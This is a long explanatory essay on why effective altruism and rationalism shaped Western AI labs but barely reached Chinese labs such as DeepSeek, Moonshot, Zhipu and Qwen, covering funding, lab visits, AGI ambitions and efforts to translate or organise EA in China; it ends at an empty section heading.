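# Why effective altruism and rationalism barely reached Chinese AI labs

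## The two movements and how they entered Western AI labs

Effective altruism and rationalism are overlapping movements that date from the late 2000s. Their members did much to make the dangers of advanced AI a subject of research and funding in Britain and the United States. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. Rationalism here means the community around the forum LessWrong, not the philosophical school. Its members prize clear thinking and have worried about advanced AI from the start. People from the two movements helped to found, staff or fund three leading Western AI companies: DeepMind (part of Google since 2014), OpenAI and Anthropic. They have almost no presence in the Chinese companies that build comparable systems, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team. A lab without effective altruists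 may still employ people who fear an AI catastrophe, and its engineers may test their models for dangerous behaviour even if they do not fear one.

### A giving pledge and a blog

EA began with charity. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Two years later, a nonprofit called 80,000 Hours began applying the same approach to careers. *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (Quillette, 2023) says the nonprofit is named after the number of hours an average person works in a lifetime. The movement adopted the name "effective altruism" at about the same time.

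Effective altruism's stock example of good giving is the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bed nets in sub-Saharan Africa. To choose between causes, effective altruists ask whether a problem is important, neglected and tractable, meaning how much is at stake, how few others are working on it, and how far extra effort would get. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile account, takes this test from the website of Coefficient Giving, the movement's dominant grant-maker, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

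Rationalism began on Overcoming Bias, a blog launched in November 2006 by the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. In March 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts from the blog to start a community site, LessWrong. According to the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, activity on LessWrong slumped after 2013, when Yudkowsky turned to writing fan fiction, and recovered after a full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017. The founding essays are mostly about errors of judgement and how to avoid them. Yudkowsky, who had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, wanted people to reason better because he had come to think that an AI much cleverer than humans would, by default, kill them.

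The two movements soon shared people and money. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy, the biggest EA funder, recommended $3.75 million over three years for Yudkowsky's institute (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). Rao, who has blogged alongside the rationalists for nearly twenty years, now treats the whole landscape as one "EA formation" (*EA Safety*, 2026). That description is fair for the institutions but less so for the members. Plenty of effective altruists care mainly about malaria or farm animals, and plenty of rationalists have never signed a giving pledge, but the two groups share an interest in AI.

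### The step from charity to AI

Two ideas connect bed nets to AI. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. An existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. With these in hand the argument runs as follows:

1. People with time or money to spare should use it where it does the most good.
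2. A person's welfare counts the same wherever, and whenever, that person lives.
3. Far more people could live in the future than are alive now, so improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.
4. An existential catastrophe would destroy that future, so even a small cut in the chance of one does a great deal of good.
5. AI far more capable than people may arrive within decades, and it could cause such a catastrophe, because nobody yet knows how to keep it under control.
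6. Few people are working on this problem, and more work would reduce the risk.
7. So reducing existential risk from AI is among the best uses of spare time and money.

Arithmetic from a 2013 paper by Bostrom illustrates how much premises 3 and 4 can matter. Suppose Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each person lives for a century. That makes 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) then saves a hundred million lives in expectation. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same cut saves 80, and bed nets may well save more lives for the money.

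But Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten. Anyone who believes a figure of that order has reason to act for the sake of people already born, without needing premises 2 to 4. Most people who fear AI probably don't rely on those premises. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and very few of them can be longtermists.

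Critics attack different premises. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects to the style of reasoning in premises 3 and 4, because large hypothetical numbers look neutral but draw attention away from harms that are immediate and harder to count. Jacobin disputes premise 6. It argues that AI safety is no longer neglected, since Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety organisation, is worth some $1.5 trillion. It also argues that AI safety is not tractable, since nobody has a robust technical plan for safe AI. The argument about tractability is stronger, because Anthropic's valuation reflects what investors will pay for a company that builds AI and is a poor guide to how much anyone spends on making AI safe.

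### DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic

DeepMind's link is to the rationalists. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010, when EA had no name and was little more than a pledge society in Oxford. Legg had written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*, and in 2011 he told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of engineered pathogens. Hassabis and Legg got to know the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became one of their first backers. Another early backer was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whom Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded of the danger from AI.

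OpenAI's link is to EA, through the funder Open Philanthropy. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended granting it $30 million over three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy said it cared more about the board seat than about anything the money would buy. It reasoned that if AI powerful enough to transform society came within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than organisations that only study the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

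People at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were closely connected, according to the disclosures at the foot of the same document. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was about to marry Amodei's sister Daniela.

Some people in the movements disliked the deal immediately. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that it also gave OpenAI the standing of a venture endorsed by the safety community. A commenter in a later EA Forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, wrote that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and urged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that such influence is hard to prove. The clearest use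 of board power came after Karnofsky had left. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021 and was one of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, though he returned within a week.

Anthropic has the closest ties of the three. Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues from OpenAI founded it in 2021. The EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* quotes Daniela as saying that Dario was a fan of the charity evaluator GiveWell "in 2007 or 2008", before EA had a name. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that another founder, Jared Kaplan, recalls a car ride with Dario when both were doctoral students, during which they discussed which charitable causes could do the most good.

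Donors close to the two movements led Anthropic's first two funding rounds, which raised $704 million. Tallinn led the first, of $124 million. Anthropic's announcement also listed Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds Open Philanthropy with his wife, Cari Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million, according to the EA Forum. He was then the best-known donor in EA and is now serving 25 years for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. These donors have since become less important among Anthropic's investors. By the time the company went public in November 2026, its largest private investors reportedly included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the big venture capital firms (Shultz 2026, *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*).

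These histories sort into five channels:

1. Founders. Legg and the Amodeis started companies already believing that AI might go catastrophically wrong.
2. Staff. Effective altruists went to work at all three labs, many of them on safety, and 80,000 Hours existed to give that sort of career advice.
3. Money. Thiel and Tallinn backed DeepMind, Open Philanthropy backed OpenAI, and Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried backed Anthropic.
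4. Research agenda. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Dario Amodei and others, working across OpenAI and DeepMind, published a method for training AI from human judgements of its behaviour, which became a standard tool of alignment. Anthropic's work on whether AI systems might have welfare of their own is a later case, on a question that few people outside EA circles discuss.
5. Shared vocabulary. "Alignment" and "existential risk" are now ordinary words at the labs. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, finds that the influential version of these ideas took form mostly within the two movements.

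Money is the easiest of these to document and staff the hardest, because people stop calling themselves effective altruists. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, another EA Forum post, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety. Counting self-declared members would miss much of the movement's influence on a Western lab.

### The quarrel of 2026

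Anthropic's leaders now disown their connection to EA. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has insisted he is not a member and that Daniela Amodei has said "I don't identify with that terminology". It also quotes Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, calling EA "not a theme of the organization". Karnofsky, however, is married to Daniela and works at the company. The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price.

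Critics of EA, including some of its own members, say it has grown too close to the companies it worries about. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the EA Forum, this happens because effective altruists take jobs at Anthropic, their shares grow valuable, and they donate the proceeds to the groups that ought to keep watch on the labs. The post compares this to regulatory capture through philanthropy and doesn't assume that anyone has bad intentions.

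Moskovitz and Tuna partly addressed this in 2025 by moving their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so as not to profit personally. But as long as the nonprofit holds the shares, the money available for good causes still rises and falls with Anthropic's value. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, gives a broader reply in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He says it would be false to equate EA with AI safety, and that global health has received much more money for many years. Jacobin reports the opposite balance for 2025 at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. Of the roughly $840 million it granted that year, nearly $490 million went to "long-term and existential risk", most of it AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Robinson and Jacobin may both be right, since he was describing the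 whole movement over many years and Jacobin one funder in one year.

The other charge is that effective altruists coordinated the call for a slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading American labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew 173 million views, and within days the heads of several labs were calling for a slower pace. The Trump administration, which fears losing ground to China, responded by attacking effective altruism. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and David Sacks, an adviser to the president, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

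*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) makes the most detailed case. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the July statement organisational support, and Wang traces both to EA. Page Hedley of Guidelight, for instance, has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had received FTX money. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) adds that Coxon belonged to the same network before joining OpenAI or Anthropic, and describes his resignation as a well-prepared media operation.

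The personal links look real, but they show only that people with EA backgrounds helped to organise a statement, not that they produced the alarm. Wang also overstates what the signatories wanted. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked for government help in building the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The executives who backed a slower pace in September included Altman and Elon Musk, who are not generally seen as agents of EA.

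Defenders offer a different explanation. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly round-up on LessWrong, argues that people were already starting to admit to fears they had kept private, and that Coxon's resignation prompted many more to do so. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, directs the charge of organised campaigning at the critics. Johnston collected over 10,000 tweets and found that accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups had written or amplified much of the criticism, though some of the busiest critics had no known ties to any of them. Johnston also grants that well-funded groups are working hard to publicise AI risk. On this evidence, there was some organised campaigning on both sides.

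### The Chinese labs

The quarrel reached Chinese readers too. In November 2026 the technology site TMTPost published the first part of *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？*, a long primer on how EA influences Silicon Valley. The primer starts from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus. American outlets had been publishing similar primers since September, so this one isn't evidence that Chinese readers knew unusually little about the subject.

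The labs those readers know best have other origins. Zhipu is the oldest of the main four. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing started it in 2019 to commercialise their work, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, in 2023. The e-commerce company Alibaba became one of its largest investors. Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou, also in 2023, with money from High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund he had co-founded. The Qwen team is part of Alibaba, which released the first Qwen models that same year.

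## What "barely reached" means and how strong the evidence is

There is no public record of an effective altruist or rationalist founding, financing or helping to govern DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or the Qwen team. This is strong evidence that none did, because founders, investors and directors of large companies nearly always appear in public records. It is harder to say how many engineers at these labs hold the movements' views, because beliefs don't appear in such records, and what outsiders know about them comes mostly from a few visits in 2026. There is also good evidence that Chinese labs have ambitious aims and that some of their staff have come across the arguments about AI risk.

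### What visitors heard

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, toured Chinese AI labs around the start of May 2026. He stopped at Alibaba's Beijing campus, then within 36 hours visited Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), Moonshot, Tsinghua University, the delivery company Meituan, the electronics maker Xiaomi and the start-up 01.ai. The researchers, many of them still students, were friendly and eager to talk about technical work.

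They had much less to say when Lambert asked about the economic effects of AI, its long-term social risks and how models ought to behave. Compared with their American counterparts, far fewer had worked-out opinions or wanted to influence the outcome. Some seemed confused by the questions, which Lambert calls "a category error to them". One answered with the writer Dan Wang's line that engineers run China and lawyers run the United States.

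At first Lambert put this down to "extreme humility". On 7 May he amended the post to say that the researchers had also grown up in a system that doesn't encourage debate about how society should change. This matters because a visitor can't easily tell whether researchers have no opinion or have learned not to voice one.

Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the same delegation, covers nine days of meetings at companies that included DeepSeek, MiniMax and the robot maker Unitree. Technicians at Moonshot argued that AI safety research was "overrated". They also saw little need for a start-up so short of computing power to study the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field). One said he worried more about AI's effect on jobs than about existential risk.

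A visitor to DeepSeek's headquarters in June, apparently on a separate trip, heard something similar. The visitor soon deleted the resulting post, *Notes on DeepSeek* (2026), but copies survive. According to the post, the company's heads of data and infrastructure were not at all concerned about a hostile AI takeover and kept bringing up job losses instead. They also said they had never met anyone from Anthropic.

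### How far to trust the visits

The samples are tiny. *Notes on DeepSeek* puts the company's staff at 300. If nine of them were effective altruists, a visitor who met two employees at random would meet none of the nine 94% of the time. Even if 90 were effective altruists, the visitor would meet none of them about half the time.

The hosts also chose who would talk, and they had a commercial interest in impressing their visitors. Lingua Sinica warns that they were "doing their best to make a favorable impression", and cites a Chinese newspaper report in which an anonymous source called the tour a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. In a comment on Interconnects, an employee of one of the labs told Lambert that rivalry between Chinese labs is real and that Lambert probably missed it because people didn't want to show it to a visitor.

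Language is another problem. About 30% of Lambert's group spoke Mandarin, and he relied on their help and on researchers with good English. Researchers with better English probably also read more American writing about AI, so relying on them could make the movements' ideas look better known than they are.

These biases work in different directions. Hosts who hoped to impress Western AI experts had some reason to sound concerned about safety, so when Moonshot's technicians called safety research overrated, they probably meant it. Puzzled or vague answers are weaker evidence, because a researcher who often thinks about AI risk but prefers not to discuss society's future with foreigners would give them too.

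There are also signs of concern that the visitors didn't record. The lab employee who corrected Lambert also argued that building superintelligence takes people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence", and complained that an engineering mindset and power often crowd out moral and political thinking. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates part of an essay on living alongside superhuman AI that the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published in September. Anyone who talks only to engineers will also miss the debate among scholars. Another commenter on Lambert's post pointed out that many Chinese scholars discuss the ethics of AI, but that engineers, who get little general education at university, tend to leave such questions to them.

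### The labs do want AGI

American analysts used to say that China wasn't "AGI-pilled", meaning that it didn't take seriously the prospect of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is an AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, gave a mild version of this view in 2025 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. He said Chinese developers were less interested in AGI timelines than in practical applications.

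That description has dated quickly. In January 2026, leaders from Moonshot, Qwen and Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a summit held by Zhipu and Tsinghua University, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. The summit's name proves little, though. In *Topology of "China AI"*, Afra Wang (2025) suspects that Chinese founders often talk about AGI because the term brings prestige and government subsidies.

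Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek is harder to explain away like that. He answered investors' questions for four hours in May 2026, and an apparent transcript began circulating online in July. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) translates excerpts and reports that Liang put up 40% of the 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) that DeepSeek was raising.

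In the transcript, Liang says the next model is meant first to help DeepSeek itself build the version after it faster. He calls this the fastest route to AGI. It is a modest form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. For now, the models only work alongside people. Liang doesn't expect AGI to arrive suddenly at a critical point, but he thinks progress may become non-linear as AI speeds up AI research. He sees no ceiling yet to what larger language models can do. He also believes AI can go beyond existing human knowledge, citing the Go program AlphaGo, which played a move no human had seen before.

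Liang hasn't confirmed any of this. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had suspended a later funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks. That suggests the transcript is at least roughly genuine, but a badly distorted version might have annoyed him just as much.

Other companies talk in similar terms. By June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) was describing Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improving AI. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), believes that Chinese firms care more about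 AGI and self-improvement than most analysts think, but admits to being an outlier. Chorzempa thinks the firms see themselves as fast followers, expecting American labs to do the hard work on alignment and security and planning to piggyback on it.

### "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled"

jacquesthibs sums up the Chinese companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The slang has no fixed meaning. In *The Three AI Pills*, an essay from the same circles, AGI-pilled people expect AI to do a lot more than it does now. ASI-pilled people expect it to do nearly everything better than they can, within their natural lifetimes. The essay puts the leading Western labs in the ASI-pilled group.

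If the summary is right, it explains much of what the visitors heard. One Moonshot technician told Lingua Sinica that AI would count as AGI once it matched him at his own job. Someone who pictures AGI that way will naturally worry about unemployment, while the argument about existential risk starts from a much more capable AI.

Liang fits the summary less well. He seems to expect AI that exceeds human knowledge and helps to build its own successors, which is close to superintelligence. Yet ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of AGI never come up in the four-hour fundraising meeting. Chief executives don't normally dwell on catastrophe when raising money, so this is weak evidence about what Liang believes. But if he is unworried, he disagrees with effective altruists mainly about whether people can control a very powerful AI, and much less about whether one is coming.

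Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has a different explanation for the gap. He told Thompson that Americans have always thought about AI in terms of AGI. When a model misbehaves or solves a big mathematical problem, they immediately ask whether AGI is close. China's leaders see AI mainly as something that will improve a huge number of industries, and Sheehan says they judge new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". He adds that this doesn't make the safety advocates wrong.

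The two movements shaped much of the American story about AI, so Sheehan's point suggests that without them China may lack a ready-made reason to read a small incident as a warning. But he is talking about political leaders, whose views needn't match those of the labs. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate about whether China is racing to build AGI, sensibly treats officials, labs and investors separately. It also seems generous to say that China's leaders have no conclusion in mind. An official who believes that AI will upgrade the country's factories could overlook a real danger as easily as an engineer in San Francisco could imagine one.

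Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks Chinese researchers picture AGI differently from Americans. Americans tend to imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence inside software, as AI builds better AI. Chinese scientists, Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, mostly expect human-level intelligence to require interaction with the physical world, and so to emerge slowly through robotics. Each vision matches what the country already has, since China has a deep supply chain for robots but too few advanced chips, while the United States has plenty of chips but is weaker in robotics.

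People who expect the slow route have less reason to fear a sudden loss of control, in which nobody can correct or stop an AI system, because they would expect warning signs first. Liang is again an exception, and an important one because Interconnects reports that the other Chinese labs regard DeepSeek as the technical leader. He told investors that DeepSeek would end up in robotics, but according to ChinaTalk he expects AI to improve itself first and then solve the problems of the physical world, which is much closer to the American view.

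### The ideas are not unknown

Some Chinese engineers know the rationalists' writing well. Afra Wang interviewed one, identified only as H, who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. H debates on LessWrong daily. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he deleted Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site that he found full of recycled content, and spent many hours on LessWrong instead. He went there for technical discussion, for example about what the transformer, the design behind modern language models, represents.

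H thinks Chinese AI suffers from "metaphysical poverty" because everyone is busy building and few people ask what the technology fundamentally is. He thinks Silicon Valley has the opposite problem of too many "philosopher kings". He agrees with Wang that few people in China believe in superintelligence, and could name perhaps only one person in the industry, Liang, who is truly committed to AGI.

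Wang assumes that there are countless engineers like H. One interview can't establish that, but other evidence also suggests it. The DeepSeek staff in *Notes on DeepSeek* listen to Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often interviews people worried about AI, and read Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whom rationalists have long admired. Volunteers have recently started more projects to bring rationalist writing to Chinese readers, and *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) lists several of them. So far, knowing the arguments doesn't seem to have turned many of these engineers into effective altruists.

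### Channel by channel

The evidence supports a different verdict for each of the five channels through which the movements entered Western labs.

1. Founders: absent, with high confidence. The founders of the main Chinese labs came from university computer science and quantitative finance. Liang resembles the founders of DeepMind in his ambition, but nothing suggests that he got it from LessWrong or from anyone in EA.
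2. Staff: probably very few, with low confidence. H shows that the number of LessWrong regulars in Chinese technology companies isn't zero. People also move between the two countries' labs, as Yao Shunyu did when he left OpenAI and joined Tencent. Nobody has published a survey of what staff at Chinese labs believe, and a survey might miss anyone who avoids the EA label.
3. Money: absent, with high confidence for any stake large enough to bring influence. DeepSeek ran on money from Liang's hedge fund until its first outside round in 2026, and Moonshot had Alibaba. Somebody in EA may well own a few Zhipu shares, which anyone can buy in Hong Kong, but that's a long way from Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board.
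4. Research agenda: present at second hand, with moderate confidence. Chinese labs also train their models on human judgements, the method that Christiano, Legg and Amodei helped to develop. One developer told Lingua Sinica that the main difficulty with the company's AI agents was stopping them from hacking websites, and that the team's safety framework drew partly on the work of METR. METR is an American evaluator that grew out of a research centre founded by Christiano. The team could use its work without meeting an effective altruist or sharing the fear of extinction.
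5. Shared vocabulary: partly present, with moderate confidence, though the words can change meaning on the way. "AGI" is everywhere. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a big online community devoted to the "way to AGI" whose members, it concludes, are more "Silicon Valley-pilled" than AGI-pilled. "Longtermism" is a trap for the unwary. Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory* lists a DeepSeek paper from 2024 called *Scaling Open-Source Language Models with Longtermism*, which sounds like a direct link to EA. In Chinese business the equivalent word, *changqi zhuyi*, usually means patience with an investment, and the paper is about developing open models over the long term.

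## Language, translation and the attempts to start groups

Effective altruists worried about what would happen to their ideas in Chinese well before DeepSeek or Moonshot existed. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, advised the movement to put off most translation, and to wait longest with Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic. Todd had lived in China for almost a year, spoke basic Chinese and had been studying how EA might fare there. Some members now blame the post for the movement's weakness in China.

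### The case for waiting

Todd worried mainly that first impressions are hard to undo. Many people in Britain and America still thought that 80,000 Hours mostly recommended "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), although it had said many times that other careers usually do more good. Old articles still online keep misleading new readers. A bad first version in Chinese could therefore hold the movement back for years, and in China it might also attract the censors.

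The translated terms were also a problem. Early translators had rendered effective altruism as *youxiao lita zhuyi* (有效利他主义). Todd thought that this sounded foreign, that its word for altruism implied great self-sacrifice, and that it resembled the name of a political ideology, which the government might not like. (*Zhuyi* is the Chinese "-ism", as in Marxism.) One candidate for "existential risk", *shengcun weiji*, differs by one character from *shenghua weiji*, the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*.

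Todd also doubted that mass publicity was worth much in any language. The standard introduction, MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, already seemed out of date, with too much about donations and too little about catastrophic risks. A few committed people may also matter more than a large audience. If two people have the same income, and one donates 20% of it while the other donates 2%, the first does a hundred times as much good if their donations are also ten times as effective.

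Todd wanted effective altruists to start with conversations, build a Chinese community of about a hundred people, test drafts on them and only then publish. He wanted the result to be a local movement rather than a translated one: "Imagine that Will MacAskill was Chinese: then what would he have written?"

The hundredfold figure is only an illustration, and it doesn't help anyone find the few committed people. For that, Todd relied on a survey of the movement, in which personal referral was the most common way people got involved and the media played a small part. But personal referral only works where the movement already has members, and it had hardly any in China.

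### Objections from inside the movement

David Moss, another effective altruist, replied that most of this was an argument against publicity campaigns and very little of it was an argument against translation. He said leaders of small groups wanted a few texts in their own language to discuss. Without these texts, members would improvise their own versions of EA, which would probably be less faithful than a translation. Todd answered that in practice people who translate a book also want to release it widely.

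Organisers in Europe drew different lessons from their experience. One from the German-speaking countries agreed with Todd. Germans could read *Doing Good Better* and a book by the philosopher Peter Singer in translation, but little of the more advanced material, and the press kept presenting EA as being about donations and Singer's philosophy, including his views on infanticide. A Czech organiser had gone ahead without much delay, was happy with the result, and warned that capable people who have to wait will find something else to do. But the same organiser called China "extremely difficult" and said it was no guide to other countries.

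Letian Wang, a Chinese effective altruist living in Australia, broadly agreed with Todd but raised two difficulties. The first was that ideas rarely stick without something to read, so Wang thought a small set of professional translations would help even a small circle of contacts. Wang conceded that the most likely recruits, elite students and urban professionals, can read English anyway. The second difficulty was that recruiting in person might be dangerous. Missionary friends had told Wang that, about ten years earlier, the police monitored their meetings, limited them to fewer than 20 people and sometimes harassed them.

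Wang couldn't say whether effective altruists would be treated the same way. If they would, Todd's advice may mistake the safer approach for the riskier one in China. The authorities can delete an article they dislike, but a foreign movement that recruits people one by one looks a lot like the organisations they watch most closely.

### Did the advice cost years?

Sasha Cooper wrote that community building in China "seems to have been stymied" by Todd's post, which Cooper considered speculative, outdated and "mildly insulting". Cooper was commenting on *EA Community Building Initiative in China*, a page on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects.

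There is some evidence that Todd's post had an influence. When a student in Shanghai asked the EA Forum for help starting a national group with courses in Chinese, many readers downvoted the request, and another user suggested Todd's post as the likely reason. Open Philanthropy made about 40 grants, totalling about $950,000, for translating writing on EA, AI safety and related subjects, before it ended the programme in that form in 2023. Its published list of thirteen languages it was keen on included Persian and Vietnamese but not Chinese. The list was not presented as complete, but Open Philanthropy cited Todd and agreed that some languages needed caution for political reasons. Todd wrote in January 2022 that the post had probably had some influence, since people still often asked about it.

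Not everything was delayed. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about how to keep AI under control, came out in Chinese in 2020 as *AI xinsheng*, and Huang Tiejun, a scientist on a committee that advises the government on AI, endorsed it. Ord's *The Precipice* also has a Chinese edition. In *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, gpcn connects both translations with a growing circle of people who work on China and the movement's priorities, but still considers it wise to avoid broad publicity. By 2022 Concordia AI had also run what it called China's first lecture series on alignment, with Christiano among the speakers, and had translated some alignment writing to advertise it.

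So Todd's advice probably did delay general introductions to EA. It seems to have delayed books about AI risk much less, and an engineer at a lab would be more likely to pick up one of those. It is also unclear how much more the movement could have done, because it had few people who both wrote well in Chinese and knew EA thoroughly. That shortage was one of Todd's reasons for waiting. In 2022, Todd revised the advice, recommending that the movement build a team of such people and then invest heavily, and praised the Tianxia Fellowship, a programme in China, as a good example.

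Waiting didn't preserve the chance to make a first impression, either. TMTPost's November 2026 primer has *youxiao lita zhuyi*, the name that worried Todd, in its title. Many Chinese readers will have first seen the name in news stories about Anthropic's stock-market listing, which effective altruists didn't write.

### Two attempts to start a group

In September 2022 a student started an EA course called the Arete Fellowship at NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese-American university that teaches in English. The advertisements avoided EA terms, and the founder took advice on names, meeting places and the wording of emails. For eight weeks, participants did assigned readings and met weekly to discuss a new topic. The format was similar to that of EA's usual introductory course, but the fellowship put more emphasis on research and measurement.

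The fellowship ran for two semesters. In the second, nine of the twelve participants attended fully and eleven said they would definitely recommend it. About four took or tried a giving pledge, about three went on to EA conferences, and one was seriously considering a career in AI safety. One participant complained that the EA readings were full of jargon and wanted other articles mixed in. Another wanted more about AI. These are good results for a small course, though the participants had chosen to be there and few answered the exit survey.

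The effective altruism group at NYU Shanghai closed for reasons that had little to do with language. Students there can spend two semesters at other NYU campuses, so organisers kept leaving. The committee that approves student clubs was friendly but worried about foreign influence, because the group had strong ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. The university also pressed the group to meet off campus or merge with an existing club. Some participants wanted to carry on after the founder left, but the founder advised them to reconsider, fearing that others might misinterpret what they said about EA, which is a bigger risk in China than in New York.

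The second attempt was still going when it last reported. An anonymous team asked on Manifund for $70,000 to build a community of effective donors in China. It said it had arrived independently at Todd's idea of a local movement. It writes its own material for Chinese readers and then brings them together in person. The team's Manifund profile page, *ChineseEA Communities*, shows 20 donations totalling $3,934, under 6% of the target. The team said most of its money came from wealthy people in China. It stays anonymous because a Chinese organisation looks better at home without a visible link to foreign platforms.

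In a short final report, posted about six months after the donations, the team said it had published "significant EA-aligned Chinese content", held more than ten events with a typical attendance of 50, and spent all the Manifund money on salary. Outsiders can't check these claims. When someone asked how the team guarded against corruption, it replied that it was quite transparent on its Chinese platforms but couldn't name them.

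If the figures are right, the project has drawn bigger gatherings than the NYU Shanghai fellowship, mostly with Chinese money. The figures also suggest that the public record undercounts Chinese effective altruists, because a group that wants to last has good reason to hide. But this team set out to recruit donors, and it doesn't mention AI in its pitch or its report.

### A Chinese critic on LessWrong

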